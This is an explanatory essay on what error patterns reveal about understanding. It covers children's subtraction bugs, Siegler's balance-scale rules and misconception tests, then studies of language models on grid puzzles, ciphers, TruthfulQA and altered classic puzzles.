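# What a language model's errors reveal about understanding and imitation

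## Why accuracy alone does not show understanding

Error analysis is the study of mistakes to infer how a person or machine arrived at their answers. Teachers and psychologists have long used it on people. Researchers now apply it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because a model can match a person's test score and still reach its answers in quite a different way. Models are usually measured by their accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions, but accuracy reflects only how many mistakes a model makes.

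Suppose two pupils, Ana and Ben, each get 12 items right on the same test of 20 subtractions. Eight of the items, such as 53 − 27, need borrowing because a lower digit is larger than the one above it. Ana misses exactly those eight, while Ben misses eight scattered over the test, some with borrowing and some without. Both score 60%, so a teacher who had only the score would have to give each of them a 60% chance on the next item, whatever it was. A teacher who had seen their answers would predict that Ana will probably fail 62 − 38 and solve 68 − 32, while Ben has about a 60% chance on either. Ana's pattern is unlikely to be luck, because if her eight mistakes had fallen at random among the 20 items, the chance of their landing on exactly the eight with borrowing would be 1 in 125,970.

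Ben's paper is harder to interpret. He may be careless, or his errors may follow a pattern that nobody has found yet. *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (Brown, Burton and colleagues, 1977) describes a boy who, whenever a column of an addition came to ten or more, wrote down the digit he should have carried and dropped the other one. His teacher believed for much of a school year that his arithmetic errors were random. For 2975 + 1828 he wrote 3191, which anyone who knew his rule could have predicted.

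Models' scores can conceal the same kind of difference. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) tested openly available language models on 1,600 puzzles. Each puzzle shows three pairs of coloured grids, before and after a transformation, and the solver has to apply the same transformation to ten new grids. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the new grids right. A model could get that score by finding the rule on 63% of the puzzles and solving all ten grids there, while solving none on the rest. It could also get that score by having an independent 63% chance of solving each grid, in which case it would solve at least one grid on practically every puzzle but all ten on only about 1%. Qwen3.5-27B matched neither pattern. It solved at least one grid on 93% of puzzles and all ten on 23%, so on 70% of puzzles it solved some grids but not others. Faulty puzzles are unlikely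 to explain much of this, since the team checked every puzzle by hand, and on 69% of them each of the ten grids was solved by at least one model.

### Why fluent answers are weak evidence

Developers build a language model in two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, they give it stretches of text with the next word missing, and the model assigns a probability to every word that might come next. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* gives the example "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he…", after which "deserved" should get a high probability and "grapes" a very low one. A separate program then adjusts the model's billions of parameters to make the actual next word more probable. Developers repeat this process over a vast body of web pages, books and transcripts. In the second stage, post-training, they turn the text-predictor into an assistant, partly by having workers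 choose the best of several responses and training the model to produce the kind they prefer. Newer models also learn by trial and error, according to Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026).

Accuracy alone does not show what kind of process produced a model's answers. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that good prediction requires a good deal of real computation: a model that has to continue a worked solution of 347 × 28 needs the algorithm for multiplying numbers of several digits. That seems right for multiplication in general, but a memorised answer would work as well for any single product. Older models did rely on something less than the algorithm. Ananya, in *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*, describes an experiment in which Nouha Dziri's team trained GPT-3 on most products of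 up to four digits by two. The model was nearly perfect on examples from its training but did poorly on new ones. Sometimes its final answer was right although the intermediate steps were completely wrong.

GPT-3 is several generations old. Nautilus also reports that ChatGPT supplied the main idea for solving a 60-year-old problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and no model can look up the solution to an open problem. But a discovery in one area of mathematics is weak evidence of how a model handles everything else, and it doesn't make the polish of an ordinary answer a better sign of understanding.

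Pretraining trains a model more directly for fluency than for anything else, and a wrong answer can be as fluent as a right one. In *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, most models translated competently in well-resourced languages, but the same models were close to chance at judging whether a sentence was grammatical. They mostly erred by accepting faulty sentences. Many of the faults were errors that native speakers often make in writing, so a model that had learned ordinary usage would tend to accept them.

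### Understanding, imitation and competence

*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) points out that "understanding" has no agreed definition. Some definitions require causal knowledge of concepts and how they relate, while others require an internal model of the world, so the same system may meet one definition and not another. A narrower working definition is enough for interpreting errors. A solver understands a kind of problem if the process it uses to answer responds to the features that make an answer correct, so that it still works when the problem is changed. Fluent imitation means producing answers that resemble correct ones without responding to those features.

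Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, compare a giant lookup table of memorised sums with a network that has learned a general method of addition. The table fails on any sum it doesn't contain. They argue that the network can add, even if its method is nothing like the one children learn at school. The working sense of understanding therefore requires generality, whether or not the process resembles a human one, and leaves consciousness aside. Error patterns are evidence only about functional understanding, roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, which *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) similarly distinguishes from the embodied, experiential understanding that people have.

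Clever Hans, a horse famous in Germany in 1904, tapped out correct answers to sums, even with his trainer absent. Melanie Mitchell's *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, a summary of her keynote at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025, recounts how the psychologist Oscar Pfungst disproved the claim that Hans could do arithmetic. Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer or when he could not see the questioner's face. He had been using the questioner's expression to tell when to stop tapping. Pfungst could not have learned this from Hans's correct answers. He needed the errors that appeared when he changed what the questioner knew and what Hans could see.

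With language models, the choice between understanding and imitation is rarely clear-cut. Communications of the ACM's *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding* describes a model that Keyon Vafa and coworkers trained on taxi journeys in New York. It gave usable routes through Manhattan, but when the researchers reconstructed its internal map, they found nonexistent flyovers and street connections. When the prompt included closures and diversions, the model produced impossible routes. Its partial map was good enough only for ordinary trips. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) conclude from studies of models' inner workings that such mixtures are typical, and that a model can run quite different mechanisms in parallel on the same task. A model may therefore understand some items on a test and not others.

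Psychologists borrow the distinction between competence and performance from linguistics. Competence is a system's capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions, and performance is how closely its behaviour meets the standard on a given occasion. Millière and Rathkopf give the examples of a student who performs well without competence by cheating, and a knowledgeable student who has the competence but panics and performs badly.

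*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can solve a puzzle without stating the intended rule, and can also state the rule but fail to solve the puzzle. The researchers used the original ConceptARC, a hand-made collection of grid puzzles, and asked each model to fill in the grid and state the rule it was applying. With the grids encoded as numbers, OpenAI's o3 got 76% right, compared with 73% for people. But about 27% of o3's correct grids came with a rule that was wrong or relied on a feature the designers had not intended, compared with about 7% for people. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to pick the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4 proposed finding the least frequent code numbers and taking the second smallest, which happened to give the right colour. When the researchers showed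 the puzzles as images, o3 produced only 29% correct grids but stated the intended rule on 40% of the puzzles.

The comparison with humans is loose, because people saw pictures while the models saw numbers, and the team could not classify about 19% of the rules behind people's correct grids. A stated rule also may not reflect the process that produced the grid, although rule and grid agreed in over 90% of the cases the team examined. Still, the results suggest that accuracy is not just a slightly noisy measure of competence, because it overstated competence in one format and understated it in the other.

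Low scores need to be interpreted as carefully as high ones. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that failing a test does not prove that a capacity is absent, because the format of the prompt alone can cause the failure. Millière and Rathkopf cite work by Hu and Frank, who asked models directly which of two sentences was better English, and separately compared the probabilities that the models assigned to sentences such as "every child has studied" and "every child have studied". The probabilities often showed more sensitivity to grammar than the explicit answers did. Some of the models in M-GATE, where grammar results were near chance, may have had the same trouble giving explicit answers.

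### What an error record contains

An error record shows which questions the solver gets wrong, what wrong answers it gives, and whether it repeats an error when asked the same question again.

Ana's paper shows why it helps to know which answers are wrong. Mondorf and colleagues sorted their puzzles by concept, so we can make a similar check for models. Qwen3.5-27B got 63% of grids right overall, but that figure does not show how much its accuracy varied between concepts. It got 83% right on puzzles about centres and 73% on "above and below", but only 40% on putting objects in order and 33% on counting.

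Wrong answers can distinguish solvers who fail the same item. A pupil who writes 34 for 53 − 27 has probably subtracted the smaller digit from the larger in the units column, while one who writes 36 has probably borrowed but forgotten to reduce the tens. Both answers get the same mark. Agreement among wrong answers is also informative, because mistakes caused by inattention would vary. *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving* (2026) found that people working on grid puzzles often arrived at the same incorrect grid, and took this as a sign that they were applying the same mistaken rule.

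It is especially important to check whether a language model's errors recur, because these models usually pick their words by a weighted random draw and so can answer the same question differently on different runs. Beger and colleagues gave each of their models 48 puzzles three times. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but the stated rule fell into the same category (intended, unintended or incorrect) on all three runs for only 54% to 56% of the puzzles they could compare. Accuracy can therefore stay steady while the rules a model states for individual puzzles vary, and a single run cannot show whether a mistake is consistent or a result of the random draw.

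### Four views of what errors show

How much one may infer from such a record is disputed. There are four main positions:

- Errors reveal the procedure behind an answer, since a consistent mistake is what a definite but faulty procedure would produce, and Brown and VanLehn could draw on an extensive catalogue of such faults in children's subtraction.
- A model's errors reflect the text it learned to predict, so that, as Mitchell reports of GPT-4, mistakes are more frequent where the right answer is an improbable string of words, even if the task is no harder.
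- Models misunderstand concepts in ways people do not, a position close to that of Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, who expect AI to combine superhuman insight with errors that few humans would make.
- Answers alone cannot identify the process that produced them, because different processes can give the same answers, and the record with children is sobering: Orey and Burton (1992), in *The Trouble With Error Patterns*, report that programs for diagnosing subtraction errors failed on about half of the pupils.

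Some of these explanations are compatible. For instance, a model could have learned a faulty procedure from its training text. The explanations differ on questions that evidence can at least partly answer. Does a model's error recur, as we would expect from a fixed procedure, or does it change from run to run? Does it depend on the structure of the problem, or on the wording and the familiarity of the answer? An examiner assumes that a person who answers certain questions correctly understands the idea. Does that assumption hold for a model? If two processes have given the same answers so far, would more questions distinguish them, or does someone have to look inside the model?

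All four views rely on errors, and models make fewer of them as they improve. Mitchell advises anyone whose model scores 88% to study the 12% it got wrong. But a model that scores 99% on a 200-question test makes only two mistakes, too few to show a pattern, so researchers have to write harder questions or alter the old ones. The new puzzles by Mondorf and colleagues did produce more errors. The language models they tested averaged 54% on the original ConceptARC, which has been public since 2023, and 31% on the new set. The models may have done better on the original puzzles partly because they had seen them in training, which the team could not rule out. The new puzzles may also be harder, since the counting ones, for example, display the count more awkwardly.

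Altered test items raise a similar doubt. Mitchell and Martha Lewis took letter puzzles such as "abc changes to abd, so what does pqrs change to?" and shuffled the alphabet. People did about as well as before, but the GPT models they tested did much worse. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models had no general ability to draw analogies. Webb and colleagues, who had earlier credited GPT-3 with that ability, replied that a shuffled alphabet forces the solver to count positions, which these models did unreliably without a tool such as a Python interpreter. If they are right, the new errors came from counting, and the shuffled puzzles did not test whether the models could draw analogies.

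## The view that errors reveal the procedure behind an answer

The case for inferring a procedure from errors is strongest in children's arithmetic, where a few written steps produce every digit of an answer. A pupil who subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in every column writes 25 for 52 − 37 instead of 15. Researchers call this the smaller-from-larger bug. A bug is a precisely specified faulty step in a procedure that produces predictable wrong answers. Anyone who claims that a pupil has a bug is predicting which items she will miss on the rest of the test and which digits she will write.

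### BUGGY and the catalogue of subtraction errors

John Seely Brown and Richard Burton turned this idea into a computer model, BUGGY, published in 1978. It used a procedural network, which Brown and colleagues had described a year earlier. The network divides subtraction into small procedures, such as comparing two digits, adding ten to a column or taking one from the next column, and records which procedures use which others. Each procedure has a correct version and, on average, two or three faulty ones. To test a diagnosis, the researchers swap in a faulty version, run the program on the whole test and compare its answers with the pupil's. A fault in one small procedure can affect every larger task that uses it. For example, the boy who wrote down the digit he should have carried when adding made the same mistake when multiplying.

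One wrong answer is seldom enough to identify the bug behind it. A pupil who borrows for the units but forgets to reduce the tens also gets 25 for 52 − 37, because 12 − 7 is 5 and she still takes 3 from 5. A problem like 62 − 44 separates the two bugs, because smaller-from-larger gives 22 and forgetting to reduce the tens gives 28.

Choosing such items is harder than it looks. Brown and colleagues built a game in which teachers set problems for a simulated pupil and tried to work out its bug. One team saw the answer 13 for 17 + 5, tried 18 + 6 and 43 + 79, and concluded that the pupil was adding the carried digit to the units digit within each column. The pupil was actually adding up all the digits in the problem. Both rules give the same answers to all three sums, but for 21 + 39 the team's rule gives 51 and the real one gives 15. The team discovered its mistake only when the game set that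 problem.

According to Orey (1987), in *Error Patterns*, the researchers then built a catalogue of 110 single bugs and 20 combinations from 1,325 pupils' answers to a 15-item subtraction test. *Rules and Principles in Cognitive Diagnosis* (Langley, Wogulis and Ohlsson, 1989) lists the eleven most common bugs. Smaller-from-larger is the most frequent, with 124 cases, nearly twice as many as any other, and most of the rest involve zeros. For example, some pupils write 33 for 50 − 23 because they take 0 − 3 to be 3, while others write 30 because they take it to be 0.

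### Why pupils make these errors and not others

A catalogue describes errors without explaining them. Brown and VanLehn (1980) proposed a mechanism in *Repair Theory*. A pupil who has forgotten part of a procedure, or never learned it, eventually reaches a step he can't carry out, which they call an impasse. A computer program would normally stop there, but a child tends to improvise a small local fix, or repair, and carry on.

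A pupil who has not learned to borrow gets stuck on 52 − 37 when he tries to take 7 from 2. If he swaps the two digits and takes 2 from 7, he gets 25, an error called the smaller-from-larger bug. If he reasons that someone with two apples who loses seven has none left, he writes 0 in the units and gets 20. He might also leave the column blank or give up on the problem. One gap can therefore lead to four different faulty procedures, depending on the repair.

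The theory also has to avoid generating errors that no child makes. A program that produced every conceivable faulty procedure would reproduce every observed bug without explaining any of them. Brown and VanLehn kept a second list, of procedures so absurd that expert diagnosticians agreed no pupil would ever follow them. They called these star-bugs, after the star that linguists put in front of an unacceptable sentence. In one star-bug, a pupil can borrow from a zero but not from any other digit, although children learn to borrow from other digits first.

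To exclude such cases, Brown and VanLehn stipulated that a general rule can't be missing while a special case of it remains. They also assumed that pupils pick up certain checks from watching worked examples, such as never leaving a gap in the middle of an answer, and reject repairs that fail them. The check against gaps ruled out a star-bug, but it also ruled out a real bug in which children leave a column blank instead of borrowing.

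With these restrictions, the theory generated 33 procedures. When Brown and VanLehn first tested it in September 1979, 16 of them were known bugs. By December the figure was 21, because five more of the predicted bugs had been discovered. Of the other 12, one was correct subtraction, one was a star-bug and ten had not yet appeared in any pupil's work. Predicting errors before anyone sees them is much better evidence for a theory than fitting it to a catalogue afterwards. But the catalogue then contained 89 bugs, so the theory accounted for fewer than a quarter of them. An extension raised the count to 43, but Brown and VanLehn left it out because they had chosen its conditions to fit the data.

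VanLehn (1983), in *Felicity Conditions for Human Skill Acquisition*, traced some bugs back to the lessons. Some pupils always borrow from the leftmost column, so they get 166 for 365 − 109 instead of 256. Every curriculum that VanLehn knew of introduced borrowing with two-column problems, where the leftmost column is also the one next to the units. A child who generalises from those examples can't tell whether the teacher meant the leftmost column or the adjacent one.

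The way pupils repair an impasse is also evidence about understanding. A pupil who knows that borrowing moves value between columns without changing the number could work out that, when the next column holds a zero, they need to borrow for that column first. Many pupils make a superficial repair instead. VanLehn inferred that they had learned the steps of subtraction but little about what the steps are for. Their written method falls short of understanding in the working sense because it does not respond to the value of each column, which determines whether an answer is right.

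### Equal scores from different rules

The psychologist Robert Siegler designed a test on which each way of thinking would produce its own pattern of errors. Children look at a balance scale with weights on both arms and predict whether it will tip left, tip right or stay level. *Rule transition on the balance scale task* (Jansen, Raijmakers and Visser, 2007) describes his four rules. Children using Rule I compare only the number of weights. Children using Rule II also consider distance from the centre, but only when the numbers are equal. Children using Rule III always consider both, and guess when one side has more weights and the other has its weights further out. Children using Rule IV multiply weight by distance on each side and compare the results, which always gives the correct answer.

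The table shows the percentage of each item type that a child following each rule would get right on average. A guess among three answers is right a third of the time. In the examples, "4 at 1" means four weights at distance 1.

| Item type | Example | Rule I | Rule II | Rule III | Rule IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance | 3 at 2, 3 at 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Weight | 4 at 2, 2 at 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
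| Distance | 3 at 3, 3 at 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Conflict-weight | 4 at 1, 1 at 2 | 100 | 100 | 33 | 100 |
| Conflict-distance | 3 at 1, 2 at 4 | 0 | 0 | 33 | 100 |
| Conflict-balance | 4 at 1, 2 at 2 | 0 | 0 | 33 | 100 |
| **All, in equal numbers** | | **50** | **67** | **67** | **100** |

Rules II and III both average 67% correct, but a child's answers soon show which rule the child is using. In a test with four items of each type, a child using Rule II would choose the side with more weights on all 12 conflict items. A child using Rule III, who guesses on those items, would do so about once in 531,000 tests.

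Accuracy can also fall as a child learns more. On conflict-weight items, children using Rule I are always right, because the side with more weights does go down. Children using Rule III know that distance matters too, but not how to combine it with weight, and they get only a third of the same items right. A test of only conflict-weight items would therefore rank children using Rule III below those using Rule I, and a test that added balance and weight items would still give full marks to children who had never considered distance. A language model's score on one kind of benchmark item could likewise drop as its method improves.

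Siegler identified the rules from children's answers, but some other evidence also supports them. What children said in his interviews broadly agreed with their predictions about the scale. Jansen and colleagues also tested how 420 children responded to teaching. Practice items that drew attention to the neglected information changed the thinking of children who used Rule I, but not of those who used Rule II. Showing children the right answer after a mistake changed both groups, but only the Rule I group had kept the change two weeks later. These differences would be surprising if the rules were merely labels for patterns of answers.

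The evidence for Rule III is weaker, and Jansen and colleagues doubt that it is a proper rule. Earlier studies that used latent class analysis, a statistical method of sorting solvers by their answer patterns, found that children classed under Rule III often switched between strategies. Some older children add weight and distance instead of multiplying them. With five weights at distance 1 on one side and two at distance 3 on the other, they get sums of 6 and 5 and choose the side with five weights. The products are 5 and 6, so the scale tips toward the side with two.

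### Wrong options and invented words

In other subjects, an error may come from a false belief instead of a faulty step. A misconception is a stable false belief that produces related errors across many questions. The physics educators David Hestenes, Malcolm Wells and Gregg Swackhamer designed the Force Concept Inventory (1992) to detect misconceptions about force and motion. The test has about 30 multiple-choice questions, and its wrong options, or distractors, express beliefs that physics students often hold. One question asks which forces act on a ball after someone has thrown it straight up, ignoring air resistance. The answer is gravity alone, but many students believe that the throw gives the ball an upward force that gradually runs out, and one of the distractors expresses that belief.

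A single choice of this kind proves little, since a student may be guessing. It is better evidence if she makes the corresponding choice about a puck sliding after a kick and a tennis ball in flight. If each question had one such option out of five, a guesser would choose it all three times in only 1 case in 125. But the method can detect only the beliefs the designers anticipated. A student with an unusual idea has to tick one of the five options, and may appear to hold a belief she doesn't have.

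Many young children learning English say "goed" for "went". They are unlikely to have heard this from adults, so they have probably extended the ending of verbs such as "walked" and "jumped" to a verb that doesn't take it. Linguists call this overregularisation. A child may say "went" for some time before first saying "goed", so anyone who counted only correct forms would conclude that the child's grammar was getting worse. But "goed" shows that the child has learned something general, while a child can learn "went" just by repeating it. The error doesn't show whether the child applied a rule or worked by analogy with a verb such as "showed", because both would produce "goed".

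When a child says "goed" instead of "went", the error is better evidence against imitation than any correct answer, because the child had nothing to imitate. This argument is harder to make for a language model, because its training text probably includes a good deal of writing about child language, in which "goed" is a standard example.

### Pupils whom the programs could not diagnose

Orey and Burton's failure rate of about 50% is for several earlier diagnostic programs combined. VanLehn gives a more detailed breakdown for one of them, DEBUGGY. This successor to BUGGY searched for the set of bugs that best matched a pupil's answers. Of 1,013 pupils, 98 made no errors and 198 made only slips, which are careless mistakes such as 7 − 3 = 5. DEBUGGY found bugs in 340 and could not diagnose the remaining 377. It therefore diagnosed 47% of the pupils whose errors went beyond slips.

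VanLehn argued that most of these failures were due to noise. Many pupils slipped so often that a test of ordinary length could not reveal the underlying bug. He therefore gave 67 pupils two tests on consecutive days, in which each item on the first closely matched one on the second. DEBUGGY failed on 44 of the 134 test papers, while analysts who compared the matching items by hand failed on only 11. But the analysts were not neutral. VanLehn acknowledged that, unlike the program, he hoped to find bugs that would confirm his theory.

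The same experiment showed that bugs are unstable. Of the 67 pupils, 35 made no errors or only slips on both days. Among the other 32, just three had the same bugs on both days. Another 12 got stuck at the same point both times but repaired the problem differently.

Repair theory can explain those 12. A pupil who improvises a repair and then forgets it will have to improvise again the next day, and may choose a different repair. Brown and VanLehn called the resulting change of bug "bug migration". In their theory, the old bug and the new one must both be repairs of the same impasse. A pupil who cannot borrow might switch from 25 to 20 as the answer to 52 − 37, for instance, but should not start making errors on columns that need no borrowing. The gap in the pupil's knowledge may therefore persist even when the faulty procedure does not. A language model whose wrong answers vary from run to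 run could also have a persistent gap.

That leaves 17 of the 32 pupils. In 13 of them, impasses appeared on one day but not the other, and the analysts could not interpret the remaining four. VanLehn conceded that his theory did not explain their behaviour.

Richard Young and Tim O'Shea (1981) offered a simpler account, with no impasses or repairs. They wrote a correct subtraction method as a list of rules for what to do in each situation, then produced bugs by deleting rules or adding new ones. To get 0 − 3 = 3, they added a rule that children could have brought over from addition, where 0 + 3 = 3. This explanation is plausible. In VanLehn's comparison of the theories, the error occurs 43 times and is the third most frequent listed, but neither repair theory nor his later version of it could generate it.

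VanLehn replied that Young and O'Shea had built the error into their model and then supplied an explanation of where it came from. They had not explained why children would carry over the rules about zero from addition but not its other rules. A theorist who may add any rule that seems plausible can match any set of errors. VanLehn counted 76 bugs observed by then, after merging some that the 1980 figures had listed separately. Young and O'Shea's model generated 10 of them, the original repair theory 12, and his own version of the theory 25. He noted that the comparison was a little unfair to Young and O'Shea, because they had worked from an earlier, shorter list.

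VanLehn's point about method is good, but it leaves a very common error unexplained. Both sides accept that a pupil who keeps writing 33 for 50 − 23 is treating 0 − 3 as 3, and they disagree only about how she came to do so. Answers are better evidence of a pupil's current procedure than of its origin. Answers alone may not be enough to identify even the procedure. Orey reports that Young and O'Shea found it crucial to see the pupils' worksheets, with their crossings-out and borrowing marks.

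Correctly identifying a child's procedure may also reveal little about what the child understands. Orey recounts an example from the psychologist Herbert Ginsburg. A girl was told that she had 24 flowers, six of them tulips and the rest daffodils, and she quickly worked out how many were daffodils. When she wrote the problem down, she got 22, which is what smaller-from-larger would give. She eventually noticed that the written answer was wrong. Her error revealed a faulty written method, but it would have been a mistake to conclude that she didn't understand subtraction.

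Orey compared error patterns with interviews in which five eight-year-olds solved problems using coins and bundles of toothpicks. He chose four of them because they made similar errors on a written test, but he found no clear connection between those errors and what he learned from the interviews. Five children are too few to support a firm conclusion. Still, the result fits VanLehn's reason for studying subtraction, which was that written arithmetic means so little to most pupils that researchers can study the procedure almost in isolation. Error analysis may work best on children's subtraction partly because children subtract with so little understanding.

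### The need for a known list of mistakes

Brown and VanLehn's *Towards a Generative Theory of Bugs* describes the catalogue as a kind of theory, one that explains a pupil's errors as some combination of bugs specified in advance. DEBUGGY could combine known bugs in new ways but could not generate new bugs. Someone had to find each bug first, which, as Langley and colleagues point out, takes extensive study of the errors people make.

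Even for subtraction, the list of bugs was hard to complete. VanLehn and two other analysts had examined the pupils' papers thoroughly and were confident that few bugs remained to be found beyond the 103 in the catalogue. VanLehn then ran a program that learned subtraction from textbook lessons, and added 44 bugs to describe its errors. When he searched the pupils' papers again, he found six of the new bugs, two of them seven times each. This supported his theory of where bugs come from, but it also showed that three experts had overlooked errors in papers they knew well.

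A catalogue of 110 single bugs allows 5,995 pairs and 215,820 sets of three, far more than a 20-item test can reliably distinguish, so diagnosis is feasible only if most combinations are unlikely from the start. Among the 375 papers in which DEBUGGY found bugs, VanLehn counted 134 different sets, 99 of which occurred only once.

Siegler's method tests for four rules, and the Force Concept Inventory tests for the beliefs its designers wrote into the answer options. Statistical models that infer skills using a Q-matrix, a table of the skills each item requires, similarly depend on someone having listed the right skills. Each method requires the researcher to know a small set of possible misunderstandings in advance. This is a reasonable assumption for schoolchildren, who learn from similar lessons and whose mistakes researchers have recorded for decades. Researchers can't assume that a language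 model's misunderstandings are few or that they resemble children's.

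## The view that a model's errors reflect the text it learned to predict

A language model that says breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck may only be continuing the question as people on the web often do, whereas a child who says so probably believes it. On this view, a model's wrong answers are evidence mainly about its training text, so researchers can better anticipate its mistakes by studying that text than by studying the mistakes pupils make. The view also predicts more mistakes when the task is rare or the right answer is an unlikely sequence of words.

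### Falsehoods that people often repeat

An imitative falsehood is a false answer that a model gives because it is common in the text it learned from. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contrasts such answers with GPT-3's attempt at 1241 × 123, which was 14,812 instead of 152,643. GPT-3 had not learned multiplication well enough, so a better text predictor should make fewer mistakes of that kind. But it should repeat popular falsehoods more often, because it more accurately reproduces what people write.

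"TruthfulQA: Measuring How Models Mimic Human Falsehoods" tested this view with 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly, on subjects such as health, law and superstition. The researchers tried the first batch on the largest version of GPT-3 and kept the 437 questions that it didn't consistently get right. They then wrote another 380 without testing them on the model. The best model was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person who could look things up online. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones from the same family. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 replied "You smash a mirror", while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck.

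Empty replies like the first one counted as truthful, which favoured small models that said little. But larger models also did worse when the researchers supplied the answers and compared the probabilities each model gave them. GPT-3 may also have failed the questions because of their odd phrasing, since Lin and colleagues had selected many of them for being hard for it. To test this, they changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, and the larger models did better on these versions. Paraphrasing the original questions made little difference. The models seem to have been responding to the questions' subject matter and not just their wording.

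These results describe older models, most of which had little training beyond text prediction. They also leave open whether a model holds anything like a false belief, because Lin and colleagues did not test whether a model that repeated one falsehood made related errors elsewhere. Prompts that encouraged GPT-3 to be truthful raised its truthfulness score, but not its share of answers that were both true and informative. It mostly replaced falsehoods with non-committal replies, so the prompts did not bring out much knowledge that was missing from its other answers.

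### Why the probability of the answer matters

In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy, Yao and colleagues argued that the same bias towards common text should affect tasks where false beliefs play no part, such as decoding a simple cipher. Autoregression here means predicting text one word at a time. They compared its after-effects with human back pain, which biologists attribute partly to walking upright with a body plan that evolved for four legs.

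Their argument starts from Bayes' rule. A model that looks for the most probable output, given an input, is in effect looking for the output that maximises

P(input | output) × P(output).

P(input | output) measures how well a candidate answer fits the input, and P(output) measures how probable that answer is as a piece of text. Only one message fits a given cipher text, so a perfect decoder would give every other message a fit of zero, and P(output) would not matter. A model's estimates are never perfect, so several messages get a fit above zero, and P(output) then favours the more ordinary ones. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a model's behaviour should look as if it multiplied these two numbers, not that it literally does.

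The rot-13 cipher replaces each letter with the one 13 places along the alphabet, so "chanted" becomes "punagrq" and "changed" becomes "punatrq". Suppose a model has to decode a sentence saying that people's names "were chanted for security reasons". If the encoded letters make "chanted" ten times as likely as "changed", but the rest of the sentence makes "changed" fifty times as likely as "chanted", then "changed" is five times as likely overall. GPT-4 did write "changed". According to the journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (2024), GPT-4 "corrected" sentences of this kind to the ordinary wording more often than it decoded them properly.

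The main experiment used 100 sentences from a news site. The researchers replaced some words with improbable ones of the same length, then shuffled the words to make the sentences even less probable. Shifting each letter back 13 places decodes all of these sentences equally well. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences but only 13% of the shuffled ones.

GPT-4's accuracy also depended on the cipher's shift. It decoded at least half the messages correctly with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, and under 3% with any other shift. Those three are the most common in web text, because 1 is the simplest, Julius Caesar used 3, and people in online forums use 13 to hide spoilers. With a shift of 10, GPT-4 decoded a sentence about a doctor of humanities as "To be or not to be". This error is much less informative than a child's answer of 25 to 52 − 37. We can work backwards from 25 to a few faulty procedures,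 but the line from *Hamlet* shows only what GPT-4 defaulted to when it couldn't decode the message.

McCoy and colleagues claimed that improbable cases are harder for models, not impossible. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), they found that o1, which OpenAI trained to work through a problem in steps before answering, was far better at rare tasks than earlier models. It formed acronyms from the second letters of words 99.9% of the time, compared with 100% for first letters, although it generated much more intermediate text for the second-letter version. But output probability still affected its accuracy, which on rot-13 ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable.

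The steps a model writes out seem to contribute to its answer, at least on shift ciphers, which move each letter a fixed number of places through the alphabet. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, found that accuracy generally fell as the shift grew, as one would expect if a model can slip at each step. Accuracy rose again between 20 and 25, probably because moving a letter back 25 places is the same as moving it forward one. Memory alone would be unlikely to produce that pattern. Yet accuracy also jumped at 13, the shift that needs the most steps but is the most common in web text. The models were apparently both counting through the alphabet and drawing on memory.

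Models in 2026 still do better on tasks that were more common in their training text. In *M-GATE*, translation quality had a correlation of 0.86 with the logarithm of each language's share of web text, though newer models are narrowing the gap between common and rare languages. This is weaker evidence for imitation than the cipher results, because people also translate better into languages they have practised more, and that is no reason to doubt that they understand the languages they know well.

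### Old answers to altered questions

A more direct test is to change a famous puzzle just enough to make its usual answer wrong. If a solver still gives the usual answer, that answer probably came from memory.

In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) altered 97 well-known puzzles to make them trivial. One is about an island with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour, and the task is to work out whether they can all end up the same colour. They can't, because each meeting changes the difference between the numbers of any two colours by 0 or 3. For only one colour to be left, the other two would both have to fall to zero, so the difference between them would also be zero. That can't happen because no starting difference is a multiple of 3. The altered version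 has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so the purple and yellow ones can pair off and all turn maroon.

The models did well on the original puzzles and poorly on the easy ones, often because they reused steps from the harder solution. They included systems trained to reason at length, such as o1 and DeepSeek R1. For 64 of the easy puzzles, the researchers also kept the logic but changed the setting, for example by turning the chameleons into football fans who switch teams. Every model did better on these versions. This comparison is the most useful part of the study because it shows that the models could do the reasoning, which rules out the simplest explanation for their errors. The familiar wording led them away from that reasoning.

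*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) found much the same with 149 variants of 25 puzzles. Eleven models were nearly perfect on the originals and much worse on the variants. Prompts that asked for more structured thinking helped, but the models still did worse on the variants than on the originals.

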